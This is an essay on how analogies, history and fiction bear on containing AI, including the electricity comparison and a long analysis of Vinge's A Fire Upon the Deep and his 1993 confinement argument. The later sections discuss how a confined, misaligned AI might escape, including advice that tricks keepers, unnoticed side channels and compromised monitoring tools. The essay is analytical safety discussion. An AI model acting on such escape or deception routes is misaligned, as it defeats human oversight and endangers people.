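# Fiction and History as Analogies for Containing AI, from A Fire Upon the Deep to the Luddites

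## What an analogy for AI claims and how to test it

Analogies are among the most common arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), especially about whether people could keep control of a system more capable than themselves. Writers have compared AI with electricity, the printing press and nuclear weapons. They also draw on fiction, such as *The Terminator*, a 1984 film in which a military computer network makes war on humanity, and Vernor Vinge's 1992 novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which researchers wake a hostile intelligence called the Blight. Critics of a new technology are often called Luddites, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s.

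Many of these comparisons concern a *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such AI exists yet, though existing systems outdo people at particular tasks, such as predicting the structure of proteins. Some researchers reject the idea altogether. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay by two Princeton computer scientists, calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

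*Containment* means restricting an AI system, physically or digitally, so that it can affect the world only through channels its operators allow. A strict version would be a computer with no network connection that prints answers to typed questions. *Escape* happens when the system gains influence outside those channels, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to reach another machine or by talking an employee into connecting it. *Misalignment* means that the system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. A misaligned system might stay contained and do no harm, and an obedient one might escape because somebody told it to. People worry most about a very capable system that is misaligned and escapes.

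Nobody can observe a superintelligence or count how often one has escaped, so people reason from cases they know. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a likeness in which different things share the same system of relations, whether or not they look alike, and notes that it lets people carry information quickly from a familiar domain to a new one. Sometimes there is little other evidence. Archaeologists found odd marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots in Peru and could not ask the potters about them. Living Peruvian potters mark their pots to identify them in a shared kiln, so the archaeologists concluded that the ancient marks probably served the same purpose. That inference is reasonable, but it compares potters with other potters, who are much more alike than a superintelligence is to electricity or a film villain.

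### Evidence, illustration and label

People use the same comparison as evidence, as an illustration or as a label. For example, one writer argues that governments will race to build advanced AI because they raced to build nuclear weapons. Here the history is evidence, so the prediction loses its support if the history is a poor match. Another writer has already argued, on other grounds, that countries will refuse any treaty that locks in a rival's lead, and mentions the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. The plan is only an illustration, and the argument would be just as strong without it. A third writer calls AI a weapon of mass destruction without further argument, using the comparison as a label that transfers people's dread of those weapons to AI. "Luddite" is another label, and "the new electricity"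 is often a flattering one.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews articles that draw this comparison and finds that they often list the differences themselves: AI is software, not a physical object like a warhead; private companies lead in AI, whereas governments led in the early nuclear years; and nothing like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Several uses of the analogy in the review still hold despite these differences, because they do not need the two technologies to be identical. For example, Dan Hendrycks and co-authors rework the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. The Cold War can suggest this idea, but judging whether it would work requires evidence about data centres and sabotage.

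A comparison can mislead when it shifts from one use to another. A speaker can fairly mention *The Terminator* to illustrate briefly what it would mean for a machine to resist its operators. But the listener may come away feeling that this has happened somewhere, when a screenwriter made it up. This is the main objection to treating fiction as evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) separates analogies meant to make a conclusion more probable from those meant only to show that an idea deserves investigation. Darwin made the weaker claim. Breeders had changed domestic animals by selection, and he thought this made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", enough to justify testing the hypothesis against the facts. Many disputes over AI seem to come from missing this distinction, when one side offers a reason to take a danger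 seriously and the other attacks it as a forecast.

### How a likeness supports a prediction

In an argument by analogy, a *source case*, the known or imagined thing one reasons from, resembles a *target case*, the thing one reasons about, in certain respects. The source case has some further feature, so the target case probably, or at least plausibly, has it too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid used this kind of argument to conclude that other planets might have inhabitants. Like the Earth, they orbit the sun and get their light from it, they turn on an axis, and several have moons.

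In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse developed a way to examine such arguments, using terms that the encyclopedia traces to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The *positive analogy* is the set of known similarities, which for Reid were the orbits, the sunlight and the moons. The *negative analogy* is the set of known differences, such as Mars being far colder than the Earth. The *neutral analogy* is whatever is true of the source case but still unsettled for the target. The predicted feature, here life, always comes from the neutral analogy, since otherwise there would be nothing to predict.

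Counting likenesses is a poor way to test an analogy, because likenesses can be real and still have no bearing on the conclusion. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds something to the probability of the conclusion, and textbooks still advise that more likenesses make a stronger analogy. A silly example by the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows the problem. "Has the same colour as", among swans, behaves logically just like "is congruent with", among line segments. In both cases, everything matches itself, matches run both ways, and two things that match a third match each other. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do, because these logical likenesses have nothing to do with flocking.

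Hesse therefore required that, in the source case, the features the two cases share be causally connected with the feature one wants to predict. Paul Bartha's more recent account (2010) has two requirements. There must be a clear connection in the source case between the shared features and the outcome, and there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference preventing it. Bartha also allows connections that aren't causal, such as proofs in geometry. For example, a square has the largest area of any rectangle with the same perimeter, and someone might guess from this that a cube has the largest volume of any box with the same surface area. To test the guess, they should check whether the steps of the proof about squares have counterparts in three dimensions. Predictions about technology nearly always rest on causes. A *relevant likeness*,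 then, is a shared feature that helps to produce the predicted outcome, so the moons in Reid's analogy are relevant only if moons help to support life.

Differences need the same treatment, and they can strengthen an argument from analogy. Microbes live in the frozen lakes of Antarctica, which gives some support to the idea that simple life could exist, or once existed, on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is today, and so less like Antarctica. But the argument is stronger for ancient Mars, which was probably a better home for life, since the microbes survive in spite of the cold. A critic who points out that AI differs from some past case therefore still needs to show that the difference weakens the comparison. If people lost control of something much simpler than a superintelligence, the difference in capability might make the comparison more worrying.

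Hesse's condition may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, from its colour to its sulphurous smell, and guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to the thirteenth, but his guess was right. However, Franklin ended his list with "Let the experiment be made", and with an uncontained superintelligence, the experiment is what people fear. A list of resemblances without an explanation of how they produce the outcome is worth much less when nobody can safely test the prediction.

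The philosopher John Norton goes further and doubts that any general formula can separate good analogies from bad. In Norton's view, each analogy depends on particular facts about its target. If so, testing an analogy for AI requires learning facts about AI, because reasoning about the source case isn't enough.

### Munich, Korea and Vietnam

Governments have made major decisions by analogy. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, recommended writing down how a past case resembles the present one and how it differs before drawing any lesson from it. An essay on AI metaphors from the Rockefeller Foundation repeats this advice and emphasizes the differences, which people are more likely to skip.

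The essay's example is the 1965 debate inside Lyndon Johnson's administration over whether to escalate in Vietnam. Some officials saw a resemblance to Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and, on the usual reading, encouraged further aggression. That resemblance was a reason to fight. According to the essay, the comparison with Korea was a reason not to escalate, because that war was a quagmire to avoid repeating.

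Yuen Foong Khong, a political scientist who studied the documents and interviewed former officials for *Analogies at War* (1992), concluded that Korea was the most influential comparison in the decisions about Vietnam. Most of those who used it were arguing for intervention, since the United States had sent troops in 1950 and South Korea had survived. Korea also affected the form of the intervention. China had entered that war as American forces approached its border, and officials who remembered this preferred gradual bombing and a limited ground war to anything that might bring China in again. More broadly, Khong found that officials relied on the comparisons to define the problem, judge the stakes and estimate the chances of success, and not just to justify decisions they had reached for other reasons.

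George Ball, the under secretary of state, did list the differences. In a memorandum of October 1964, he pointed out that in Korea the United States had acted under a United Nations mandate, in support of a stable government, against an open invasion across a border. None of this held in Vietnam. Ball lost the argument, so the two-column list does not guarantee a good decision. But he was right about which features mattered, because a foreign army is of limited use to a government that cannot hold its own country together. The episode also shows that a source case can support more than one lesson, since Korea could stand for a rescue or for a quagmire, depending on which part of the war one had in mind.

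### Maas's 55 analogies

The stock of comparisons for AI is much larger than the stock for Vietnam. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, collected 55 of them in 2023 for the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* and grouped them by the aspect of AI that each one picks out:

| Category | What it describes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Brain, alien, black box, trick |
| Operation | How AI works | Evolutionary process, agent, pattern-matcher |
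| Relation | How people stand towards AI | Tool, animal, slave, "mind children" |
| Function | What people use AI for | Adviser, judge, weapon, the new electricity |
| Impact | Unintended risks, benefits and side effects | Pollutant, usurper of human decisions |

Maas also describes five stages at which a metaphor can affect what a society does about a technology. It can influence what gets invented. Soviet philosophers of the 1950s rejected comparing man with machine, research moved away from "thinking machines" towards the management of large systems, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. A metaphor can also influence who studies a technology. The likeness between program code and legal text, for example, helped draw lawyers in. At the next stage, it affects whether officials take up an issue. Campaigners who focused on the injuries from blinding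 lasers and antipersonnel mines won more support than those who warned of "killer robots".

Once officials are working on a policy, the frame influences which remedies they consider. If AI is a "product", product-safety law looks like the natural instrument, although it does little about dangers that arise while a system is still in development. The frame also matters at the last stage, in legislation and the courts. Artists who sued the makers of image generators described the software as a collage tool containing compressed copies of their pictures. Critics of that description preferred to compare the software to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The collage sounds like infringement, while the inspector sounds like fair use or something copyright law doesn't cover.

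Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order policies, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures, though most of them still favoured law and order. *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent studies, describes a project by Cheng and colleagues that collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from a representative sample of Americans over twelve months. The metaphors became warmer and more humanlike, but the competence they implied fell. Both qualities predicted trust in AI and use of it better than demographics alone. This is a correlation, and trust may influence the choice of metaphor, since someone who already trusts a chatbot will probably choose a friendlier image. The overview found no academic study of the metaphors used in AI safety itself, such as "guardrails".

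Maas writes that a metaphor "in some sense" cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable to a purpose. That seems fair for frames and labels, but it doesn't hold for comparisons used as evidence. For example, the claim that AI will transform the economy as slowly as electricity did is a forecast that could turn out to be wrong.

### The electricity comparison

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, called AI "the new electricity" in a 2017 talk at Stanford. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, complain that such comparisons convey size without specifying which property they rest on. They ask where in human life a technology intervenes, since its effects can differ from one area to another. The telegraph sped up news reports, and in commodity markets it helped create modern financial speculation. They also distinguish consequences of a technology's mechanism from those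 that depend on circumstances. The printing press's mechanism explains why copies of a book are identical, but the break-up of the Catholic Church also required vernacular translations and the protection of local princes.

Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the comparison avoids much of this complaint because they say what they are using it to show. They count even transformative technologies, such as electricity and the internet, as "normal", and predict that AI's large economic effects will take decades. They argue that an invention has to go through several steps first. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and then organisations, laws and habits adjust. Each step can only happen so fast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same argument, Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as the historical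 example of the last step.

The economic historian Paul David told that story in a well-known 1990 paper. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the old system of shafts and belts, and they gained little. The big improvements came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took new designs, new skills and a generation of managers willing to try. In the source case, then, the gains were delayed because factories had to reorganise first. AI shares that feature today. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model still has to decide who checks the model's answers and who is liable for mistakes.

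The speed at which people have taken up AI counts against this. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from the company that makes the Claude models, said that 40% of American employees used AI at work, double the share two years earlier. It noted that electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households after it reached cities, and that the internet took about five years to reach adoption rates that AI reached in two. Narayanan and Kapoor respond in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that access is a poor measure of diffusion, by which they mean how much people use a technology and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. Narayanan's slides similarly show that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but that it accounts for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

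These figures date from 2025, which is a long time ago in this field, and the guide reports that one of them changed quickly. Use of the thinking models jumped when OpenAI made the choice of model automatic, so a product change removed that barrier without any reorganisation. Other barriers are harder to remove. According to the guide, air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, even though everyone knows the drawbacks of the delay.

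A deeper difference concerns the cause of the delay, since an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the view that highly capable AI might adapt itself to each organisation, learn on the job and remove its own obstacles to deployment, which would make the old pattern of delay a poor guide to what comes next. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles are in law and institutions, and that better technology cannot remove them. Both points have some merit. Software firms, which can change their methods without asking a regulator, have moved much faster than hospitals. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, reports that the programming tool Claude Code is about 90% written by Claude Code itself. Electricity is decent evidence that gains across a whole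 economy lag behind capability, but weaker evidence about a future system that could do the reorganising itself.

Loss of control is another question, and most of the features that matter for adoption have little to do with it:

| Feature | Compared with electricity | Bearing on speed of adoption | Bearing on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful in nearly every industry | Like | Each industry has to adapt separately | Slight: more places where a failure could do harm |
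| Full gains require new ways of working | Like | Strong: the main historical cause of delay | None |
| Law and liability restrict use | Like | Slows it | Some, if operators obey the rules |
| Runs on networks already in place | Unlike: customers had to wait for wiring | Speeds it up | Real: an escaped system could use the same networks |
| Could help with its own installation | Unlike | Could speed it up greatly | Real: the helper needs wide access |
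| Can pursue a goal and plan around obstacles | Unlike | Some: it widens the range of work AI can do | Decisive |

Electricity is dangerous, and people contain it with insulation, fuses and wiring codes. But a current does not search for gaps in the insulation or change during an inspection. People who argue about containing AI disagree about whether an AI system would do such things, and a century of safe wiring is not evidence for either side. Maas's entry for "the new electricity" is consistent with this, since the policy issues it lists are all economic, from returns to scale to inequality.

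Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that the economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other. Their safety argument is that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this does not look especially hard. That claim needs engineering evidence. The 2026 reply disputes the link between the two arguments, on the grounds that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and does not show that AI belongs in the same class as electricity. The reply is right on this point, but it then puts AI in a class of its own, as the first technology that can act on the world with its mind, and a class with one member does not provide a basis for predictions either.

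Slow adoption might still improve safety indirectly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, so a slow spread leaves time to notice and fix faults. The argument depends on that premise, because a system that escaped from its developer's computers could do harm before any bank or hospital had bought it. The history of electricity can't show whether this could happen, because a dynamo in its inventor's workshop posed no danger to the town.

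### Questions to put to any comparison

Maas closes with questions for judging metaphors, mainly about which features a metaphor highlights and which it hides. A comparison used as an argument about AI needs to be tested with harder questions.

1. Is it evidence, illustration or a label? If it is an illustration, find the argument underneath and judge that.
2. What exactly does it predict? "AI is like electricity" predicts nothing until somebody adds "so its economic effects will take decades".
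3. Did the source case happen, and did it happen the way people tell it?
4. What produced the outcome in the source case, and does AI share that cause?
5. Which differences affect that cause, and do they make the outcome for AI less likely or more?
6. Is there another source case, just as close, that points the other way?

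## A Fire Upon the Deep and Vinge's argument against confinement

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, wrote about containing AI in both a novel and a paper. The novel, *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), which shared the Hugo Award for best novel, tells how researchers lose control of a superintelligence. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA symposium, argues that confining one would not work. The two works describe different failures, though people often confuse them. In the novel, researchers build the dangerous mind by following instructions they don't understand. In the paper, the mind already exists and gives its keepers advice that leads them to release it. The paper also makes an argument whose premises a reader can test, while the novel can only illustrate a danger.

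### The plot of the novel

Vinge expected superhuman machines within decades, and this made the far future hard to write about, since he did not think he could describe minds so much greater than his own. His way round the problem was to make intelligence depend on place. The galaxy in the novel has four "Zones of Thought", arranged from the centre outwards:

| Zone | What can exist there |
|---|---|
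| Unthinking Depths (around the galactic centre) | Only minimal intelligence of any kind |
| Slow Zone (includes Earth) | Human minds, but no true AI and no travel faster than light |
| Beyond | AI, faster-than-light ships and a network linking many civilisations |
| Transcend (outermost) | Superintelligences, known as Powers |

A ship that flies inwards gradually loses computing ability. A Power can't function fully outside the Transcend, so people in the Beyond can usually live undisturbed. Vinge later called the Zones a "playing field" on which he could try different possibilities.

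The story begins in the lowest part of the Transcend, where researchers from a human civilisation called Straumli Realm have found an archive about five billion years old. To read more of it, they have to build the machines and run the programs it describes, which the novel calls recipes. *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep*, a long personal review, quotes the passage in which the researchers reassure themselves that the archive isn't alive, that they are using their own trusted automation, and that the network they have built from the recipes is faster than anything at home "but surely safe". Every recipe works and opens more of the archive. But the recipes are also assembling the Blight, a hostile superintelligence defeated long ago, which gradually takes over the laboratory.

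Two self-aware programs that came into being during the same process help the humans prepare to flee. Most of the adults leave in one ship, which the Blight destroys by flashing a laser at a sensor on the ship's drive. The ship's software must respond to that sensor for the jump to succeed, and its response opens a backdoor that the Blight had planted earlier through the laboratory's equipment on the ground. A second ship escapes with the children in cold sleep and lands on a planet of dog-like creatures, the Tines, who have roughly medieval technology. The Countermeasure, a device from the same archive that can stop the Blight, is hidden aboard.

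The rest of the Beyond has records of malevolent Powers, which appear about once a century and last about ten years, and wrongly assumes that the Blight is another of these. The analogy is reasonable, but it fails because the features the cases share, such as malice and an origin in the Transcend, didn't limit the earlier Powers to ten years. The Blight goes on to seize whole civilisations and kill Old One, a Power that has been investigating it.

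The Blight can also take control of any member of the Skroderiders, a plant-like species of traders. The two Riders who crew the rescue ship had no idea of this. Riders have poor short-term memories and can't move about by themselves, so they ride on wheeled machines called skrodes, which make up for both limitations. An unknown benefactor gave them the skrodes billions of years ago. Meanwhile, messages on the network accuse humans of spreading the Blight, and fanatics destroy the largest human civilisation. One poster, whom readers of the network have no reason to take seriously, asks whether humans have six legs, which is the number of wheels on a skrode.

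The rescuers reach the Tines' planet shortly before the Blight's fleet. Pham Nuwen, a man whom Old One had rebuilt as its agent, sets off the Countermeasure, which pushes the Slow Zone outwards by thousands of light-years. AI and faster-than-light travel stop working throughout the affected region. This destroys the Blight, but it also kills Pham, and trillions of others die because their civilisations depended on machines that no longer function.

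A sequel, *The Children of the Sky* (2011), follows the rescued children ten years later. They grew up with automation close to superhuman, and the best computer they have now seems to them like a pocket calculator. Some of them rebel, largely because they want their old tools back whatever the risk. The remedy may not be permanent either. *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* points out that what is left of the Blight's fleet should be moving slowly through the Slow Zone, but it has bursts of speed that should be impossible there.

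### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

Vinge's 1993 paper is about what he called the Singularity, the point at which technology produces minds greater than human ones and existing ways of predicting the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued with Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. According to Vinge, Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligences were coming soon and threatened the human status quo, but thought people could confine them with rules or physical barriers, examine their results and use them safely.

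Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical", and supported this with a thought experiment in which you are shut in your house with only a limited data link to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you. Over some years of your time, he wrote, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. In the magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), the prisoner merely finds "a way to escape". The earlier wording is better because it identifies the weak point, which is that the keepers want something from the prisoner and let it out while trying to get it.

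The arithmetic is simple. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds outside.

| Time for the keepers | Time for the prisoner |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 32 seconds | 1 year |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2,700 years |
| 1 week | 19,000 years |

The prisoner could therefore do ten years of planning in a little over five minutes of the keepers' time. Over a weekend, it could think for longer than all of recorded history.

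Vinge does not lay out his premises, but the argument seems to need five:

1. The AI thinks far faster than the people guarding it.
2. It can send them messages, and they act on some of them.
3. It has some aim that it could pursue better outside.
4. Given enough time to think, it can find advice that is useful and also leads to its release.
5. The keepers can't reliably recognise such advice before acting on it.

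If all five premises hold, keepers who keep using the AI will eventually let it out. The second premise is hard to avoid, since an AI whose answers nobody uses might be safe but would be a waste of money, while the other four are more doubtful.

The third comes from asking readers to imagine themselves in the house. People who are locked up want to leave, but a machine needn't share human feelings about captivity. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* presents a 1998 debate for which the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's ideas. Thirteen did so, and Vinge answered each of them. In that debate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related point, that it is a mistake to suppose a mind will revolt once it is clever enough. In his view, a superintelligence would keep the values its makers gave it unless they made a serious error, and those values could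 be very strange. His example was a machine whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible.

The park-bench machine shows how to repair Vinge's premise. It doesn't resent its keepers or long for freedom, but it has a reason to escape because confinement makes it harder to build benches. The argument therefore requires a goal that extends beyond the conversation, but not a human wish to be free. A system that cared only about answering the present question correctly would have no reason to plan an escape. Vinge's thought experiment leaves open whether developers can build such a system and know that they have done so.

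### Whether speed can replace information

Suppose the door of the house has a combination lock and nothing inside gives a clue to the number. The prisoner couldn't work it out even by thinking for 19,000 years. It would have to try numbers or trick a keeper into disclosing the right one, and both happen at the speed of the outside world. If the keepers exchange one message a day with the prisoner, it gets 365 replies a year however fast it thinks, and it experiences a wait of 2,700 years between them.

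Max More, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 debate, made this objection in general terms. A very fast mind of human quality would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and it would need money and the cooperation of slower people to change the world. Vinge had already given a partial answer in his paper. People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can run "what if's" in their heads, and a machine could run such simulations much faster still. This holds when the simulator knows the rules. A prisoner who knew enough physics could test a radio design without building one. But to simulate how a particular keeper would respond to a request, the prisoner would need facts about that keeper, which it could get only from observation or records.

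Some problems also grow too quickly for speed to help much. If adding one element to a problem doubles the work, a mind a million times faster can handle only about 20 more elements in the same time, because 20 doublings multiply the work by roughly a million. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, argued in the debate that even a dominant AI would face limits from physics and computer science, and cited a problem that no known kind of computer can solve efficiently. Vinge accepted that some clear goals are unattainable. But escaping may not be a problem of this kind. Human prisoners have escaped without thinking faster than their guards, usually because someone made a mistake.

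More's objection about information also depends on what the prisoner knows at the start. Vinge's prisoner has only a trickle of data, while a modern language model begins with a very large body of human writing, including computer security manuals and accounts of successful frauds. It would still lack some local facts, such as who is on duty, but it would have a good idea of the mistakes people on duty tend to make. The objection is therefore weaker for today's AI than for Vinge's prisoner.

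Vinge thought that the quality of a mind mattered more than its speed. He called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, although three weeks would give it more than 50,000 years of its own time. "Strong superhumanity" meant a better kind of mind, and to illustrate the difference he asked whether a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. The fast prisoner is therefore the weaker case, but readers can imagine being in its position. A strongly superhuman prisoner might need less time to escape, because it could notice possibilities that its keepers would never think of.

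### Whether a narrow channel helps

Keepers could respond by restricting what the AI may send. Suppose the AI may only name one compound from a list of 1,024 that the keepers are willing to test. Its answer carries ten bits of information, since ten yes-or-no choices pick out one item from 1,024. The worst it can do with a single answer is name the worst compound on the list, which the keepers have already agreed to test.

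Free text is different because nobody can decide in advance which of the possible pages are safe. A page has around 2,000 characters, and English carries about one bit per character by a common estimate, so the number of possible pages has more than 600 digits. A narrow channel therefore works best when the keepers can consider every possible message beforehand, but this also limits what they can learn, because the AI can't suggest a compound they left off the list. They still have to watch for combinations, since choices that are harmless one at a time might do something unexpected together. Ten bits a day comes to 3,650 bits in a year, more than the roughly 2,000 bits in a page of text.

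The keepers also need to know every channel. In the novel, the crew of the escaping ship did not think of a drive sensor as a way for the Blight to send them anything. Engineers know this problem well, because an attacker looks for anything that one side can affect and the other side will respond to, including connections the designer did not count because they were never meant to carry messages.

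### Whether keepers can check the advice

Drexler's proposal depends on people being able to examine a machine's results, which can be much easier than producing them. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number may take enormous computation, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. Similarly, if an AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small program can check each step. If every step passes, the theorem is true whatever the AI's motives were. For questions like these, a confined AI cannot use its speed to pass off a false answer as a true one.

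When people follow advice, they can usually check that the result does what they asked for, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing more, because they would have to know what to look for. Someone who asks for a faster computer network can measure its speed, but that test won't reveal what else the design does. The recipes in the archive would have passed it easily. The same problem arises with a long computer program, a new drug or a plan for reorganising a bank.

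A longer check does not by itself help the prisoner. If the keepers spend a month on one piece of advice, the prisoner has more than 80,000 years to think, but it learns nothing new during that time and can't change what it has already sent. The delay mainly hurts the keepers, who have to wait a month for anything useful and may be tempted to check less carefully.

One of the main disputes in 1998 was whether people could understand the advice. Vinge had compared a person facing a superhuman mind to a goldfish facing a person. Hanson answered that goldfish can't understand people because they can't think abstractly, whereas humans can, and that groups of people already manage systems too complex for any one member. If so, keepers could divide a complicated design among many specialists. Vinge said he had no decisive argument against this and had found it more plausible over the previous five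 or ten years. He now thought the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but have extraordinarily good "intuition" supplied by the processes beneath it.

This concession seems to help the keepers less than Hanson might have hoped. A chess master can explain a calculation move by move, but often can't say why a position feels wrong. If an AI's best advice came from something like intuition, its explanation might be easy to understand and still not be the reason for the advice. The keepers would have to test the advice itself, and would again face the problem of unknown side effects.

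Anders Sandberg, another contributor, doubted that anyone would develop superintelligence in isolation, and expected plenty of earlier prototypes and competing groups. Keepers could then check a powerful AI's work with slightly weaker systems that they had reason to trust. Vinge's thought experiment has no such systems between the fast mind and its slow keepers, which makes the keepers more helpless than they would need to be. But this kind of checking works only if the weaker systems are capable enough to spot a trick and don't share the stronger one's faults.

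Vinge's argument makes it doubtful that people can safely take open-ended advice from a mind with hostile aims if they have no good way to check it. It does not show that confinement is impractical in general, because some useful answers, such as proofs, are easy to check. Drexler might have made this point, but although he was one of the 34 people Hanson invited to comment, he was not one of the thirteen who did. The disagreement is about how much of what people want from AI consists of answers they can check, and proofs are only a small part of what they want.

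### Whether competition removes the rules

Drexler had also suggested building rules into the machine, like the laws Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots. Vinge called the Asimov dream "a wonderful one" but argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a device clearly less capable than versions without them, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous versions. He thought a legal ban would fail for a similar reason, because it would only ensure that someone else got the technology first.

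This argument has two premises, and neither requires a million-fold difference in speed or a machine that tries to escape. The first is that safety reduces ability. Some rules do reduce it, since an AI that must ask permission before every action will do less in a day than one that doesn't. But a rule against deceiving the user makes an assistant more valuable to its buyer. Vinge's argument applies only to rules that are necessary for safety and reduce ability, and he does not show how many there are.

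The other premise is that buyers and governments will choose more capable AI over safer AI. People often pay more for a safer product when the danger is to themselves. Markets are much less reliable at rewarding safety when the danger falls on strangers, or when buyers can't tell which product is safe. Both could easily be true of a misaligned AI, since its owner would receive all the profit from using it while everyone shared the risk of an escape, and it might behave well before it was sold.

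Military competition is the worst case. In his 1998 replies, Vinge imagined two states that each believe the first to achieve superintelligence will win outright. They spy on each other with ever better technology, the race speeds up, and in the last few hours both take very large risks. He thought this "might be a real extinction event". A state in that position might knowingly give up safeguards because it feared its rival more than the danger of going without them.

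Competition also works against physical confinement. An AI on a computer with no network connection is a less useful product than one that can read email and run programs, so its owner has a commercial reason to connect it even if it never fools anyone with clever advice. The argument about competition seems more relevant to present-day AI than the better-known prisoner analogy, though Vinge gave competition only a few lines.

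### What an escaped mind would still need

An AI could escape confinement without taking control of the world. The novelist and physicist Gregory Benford argued in 1998 that minds beyond human understanding would still have physical needs, and would have to deal with the rest of humanity to get anything done. Vinge disagreed because he expected them to have their own infrastructure soon. Neither gave much detail. More's point about experiments and money also applies here, because factories and power stations take time to build even when the designer is brilliant.

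The time this takes could matter a great deal. If an escaped system depended for years on electricity and equipment that people controlled, they might notice it and shut it down. That dependence would protect them less if the system could persuade or pay people to help it, as human criminals do. Vinge expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he wrote would be "ever so much safer". A slow transition would also let keepers practice on systems only a little cleverer than themselves, whereas the first prisoner in his thought experiment is already a million times faster than its guards.

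### Which parts of the novel carry over to AI

The strongest likeness is that the Straumli researchers run something they don't understand. Engineers set up a training process that adjusts a huge number of numerical values in a modern AI model, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They then study the result, which can surprise them. The likeness is relevant because the researchers' ignorance helps cause the disaster in the novel. They could have stopped if they had been able to read the recipes properly. Vinge's paper comes even closer to current practice. In it, he predicted that the event might surprise the researchers themselves, and imagined them saying, "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters".

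However, no enemy wrote the training process, whereas somebody wrote the archive's instructions to deceive whoever found them. The analogy supports the claim that developers could miss a dangerous property in what they have made, but not the claim that this property would be malice.

People can also have false confidence in isolating real AI systems. The novel's researchers worked in a remote laboratory and thought about what might get out of the archive, but paid less attention to the machines they were building for it. Similarly, a barrier around a model doesn't stop people from carrying its work outside when they copy code it has written onto their own computers. Many developers today, however, connect AI systems to the internet and depend on monitoring instead of isolation. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that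 several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

The least obvious similarity is the compromised tools. The Blight gets into the ship through equipment that the crew trusted, and controls the Riders through machines they can't live without. The Riders are sincere, and one of them, Blueshell, dies rescuing a child, so questioning them about their loyalty would have revealed nothing. An AI company that used one model to write the software for monitoring another would have a related problem if the first model were unreliable. The tool used for checking needs to be independent of the thing it checks. The Blight's hold on the Riders, though, depends on preparations made billions of years earlier, and a newly trained AI would have no agents prepared for it in advance.

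The Zones have no counterpart in reality. In the novel, they give people places to flee where a superintelligence can't follow, whereas computers work equally well everywhere on Earth. But the Zones also explain why the Blight grows so quickly, since it wakes in the Transcend. In one passage, ten seconds bring more change than ten thousand years of human civilisation. Taken literally, that is a speed-up of more than thirty billion times, some thirty thousand times greater than in Vinge's thought experiment. Real AI runs on chips that people have to manufacture, power and cool, so the novel is a poor guide to how much warning there would be.

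The Blight is also a bad model for AI. It is already complete when the story begins, with old enemies and plans for conquest, and it is unusually cruel for a Power. Most Powers have little interest in harming lesser beings, so the novel doesn't portray superintelligences as naturally hostile. Bostrom's park-bench machine is a better starting point for thinking about misalignment, because it has no history and no hatred of anyone.

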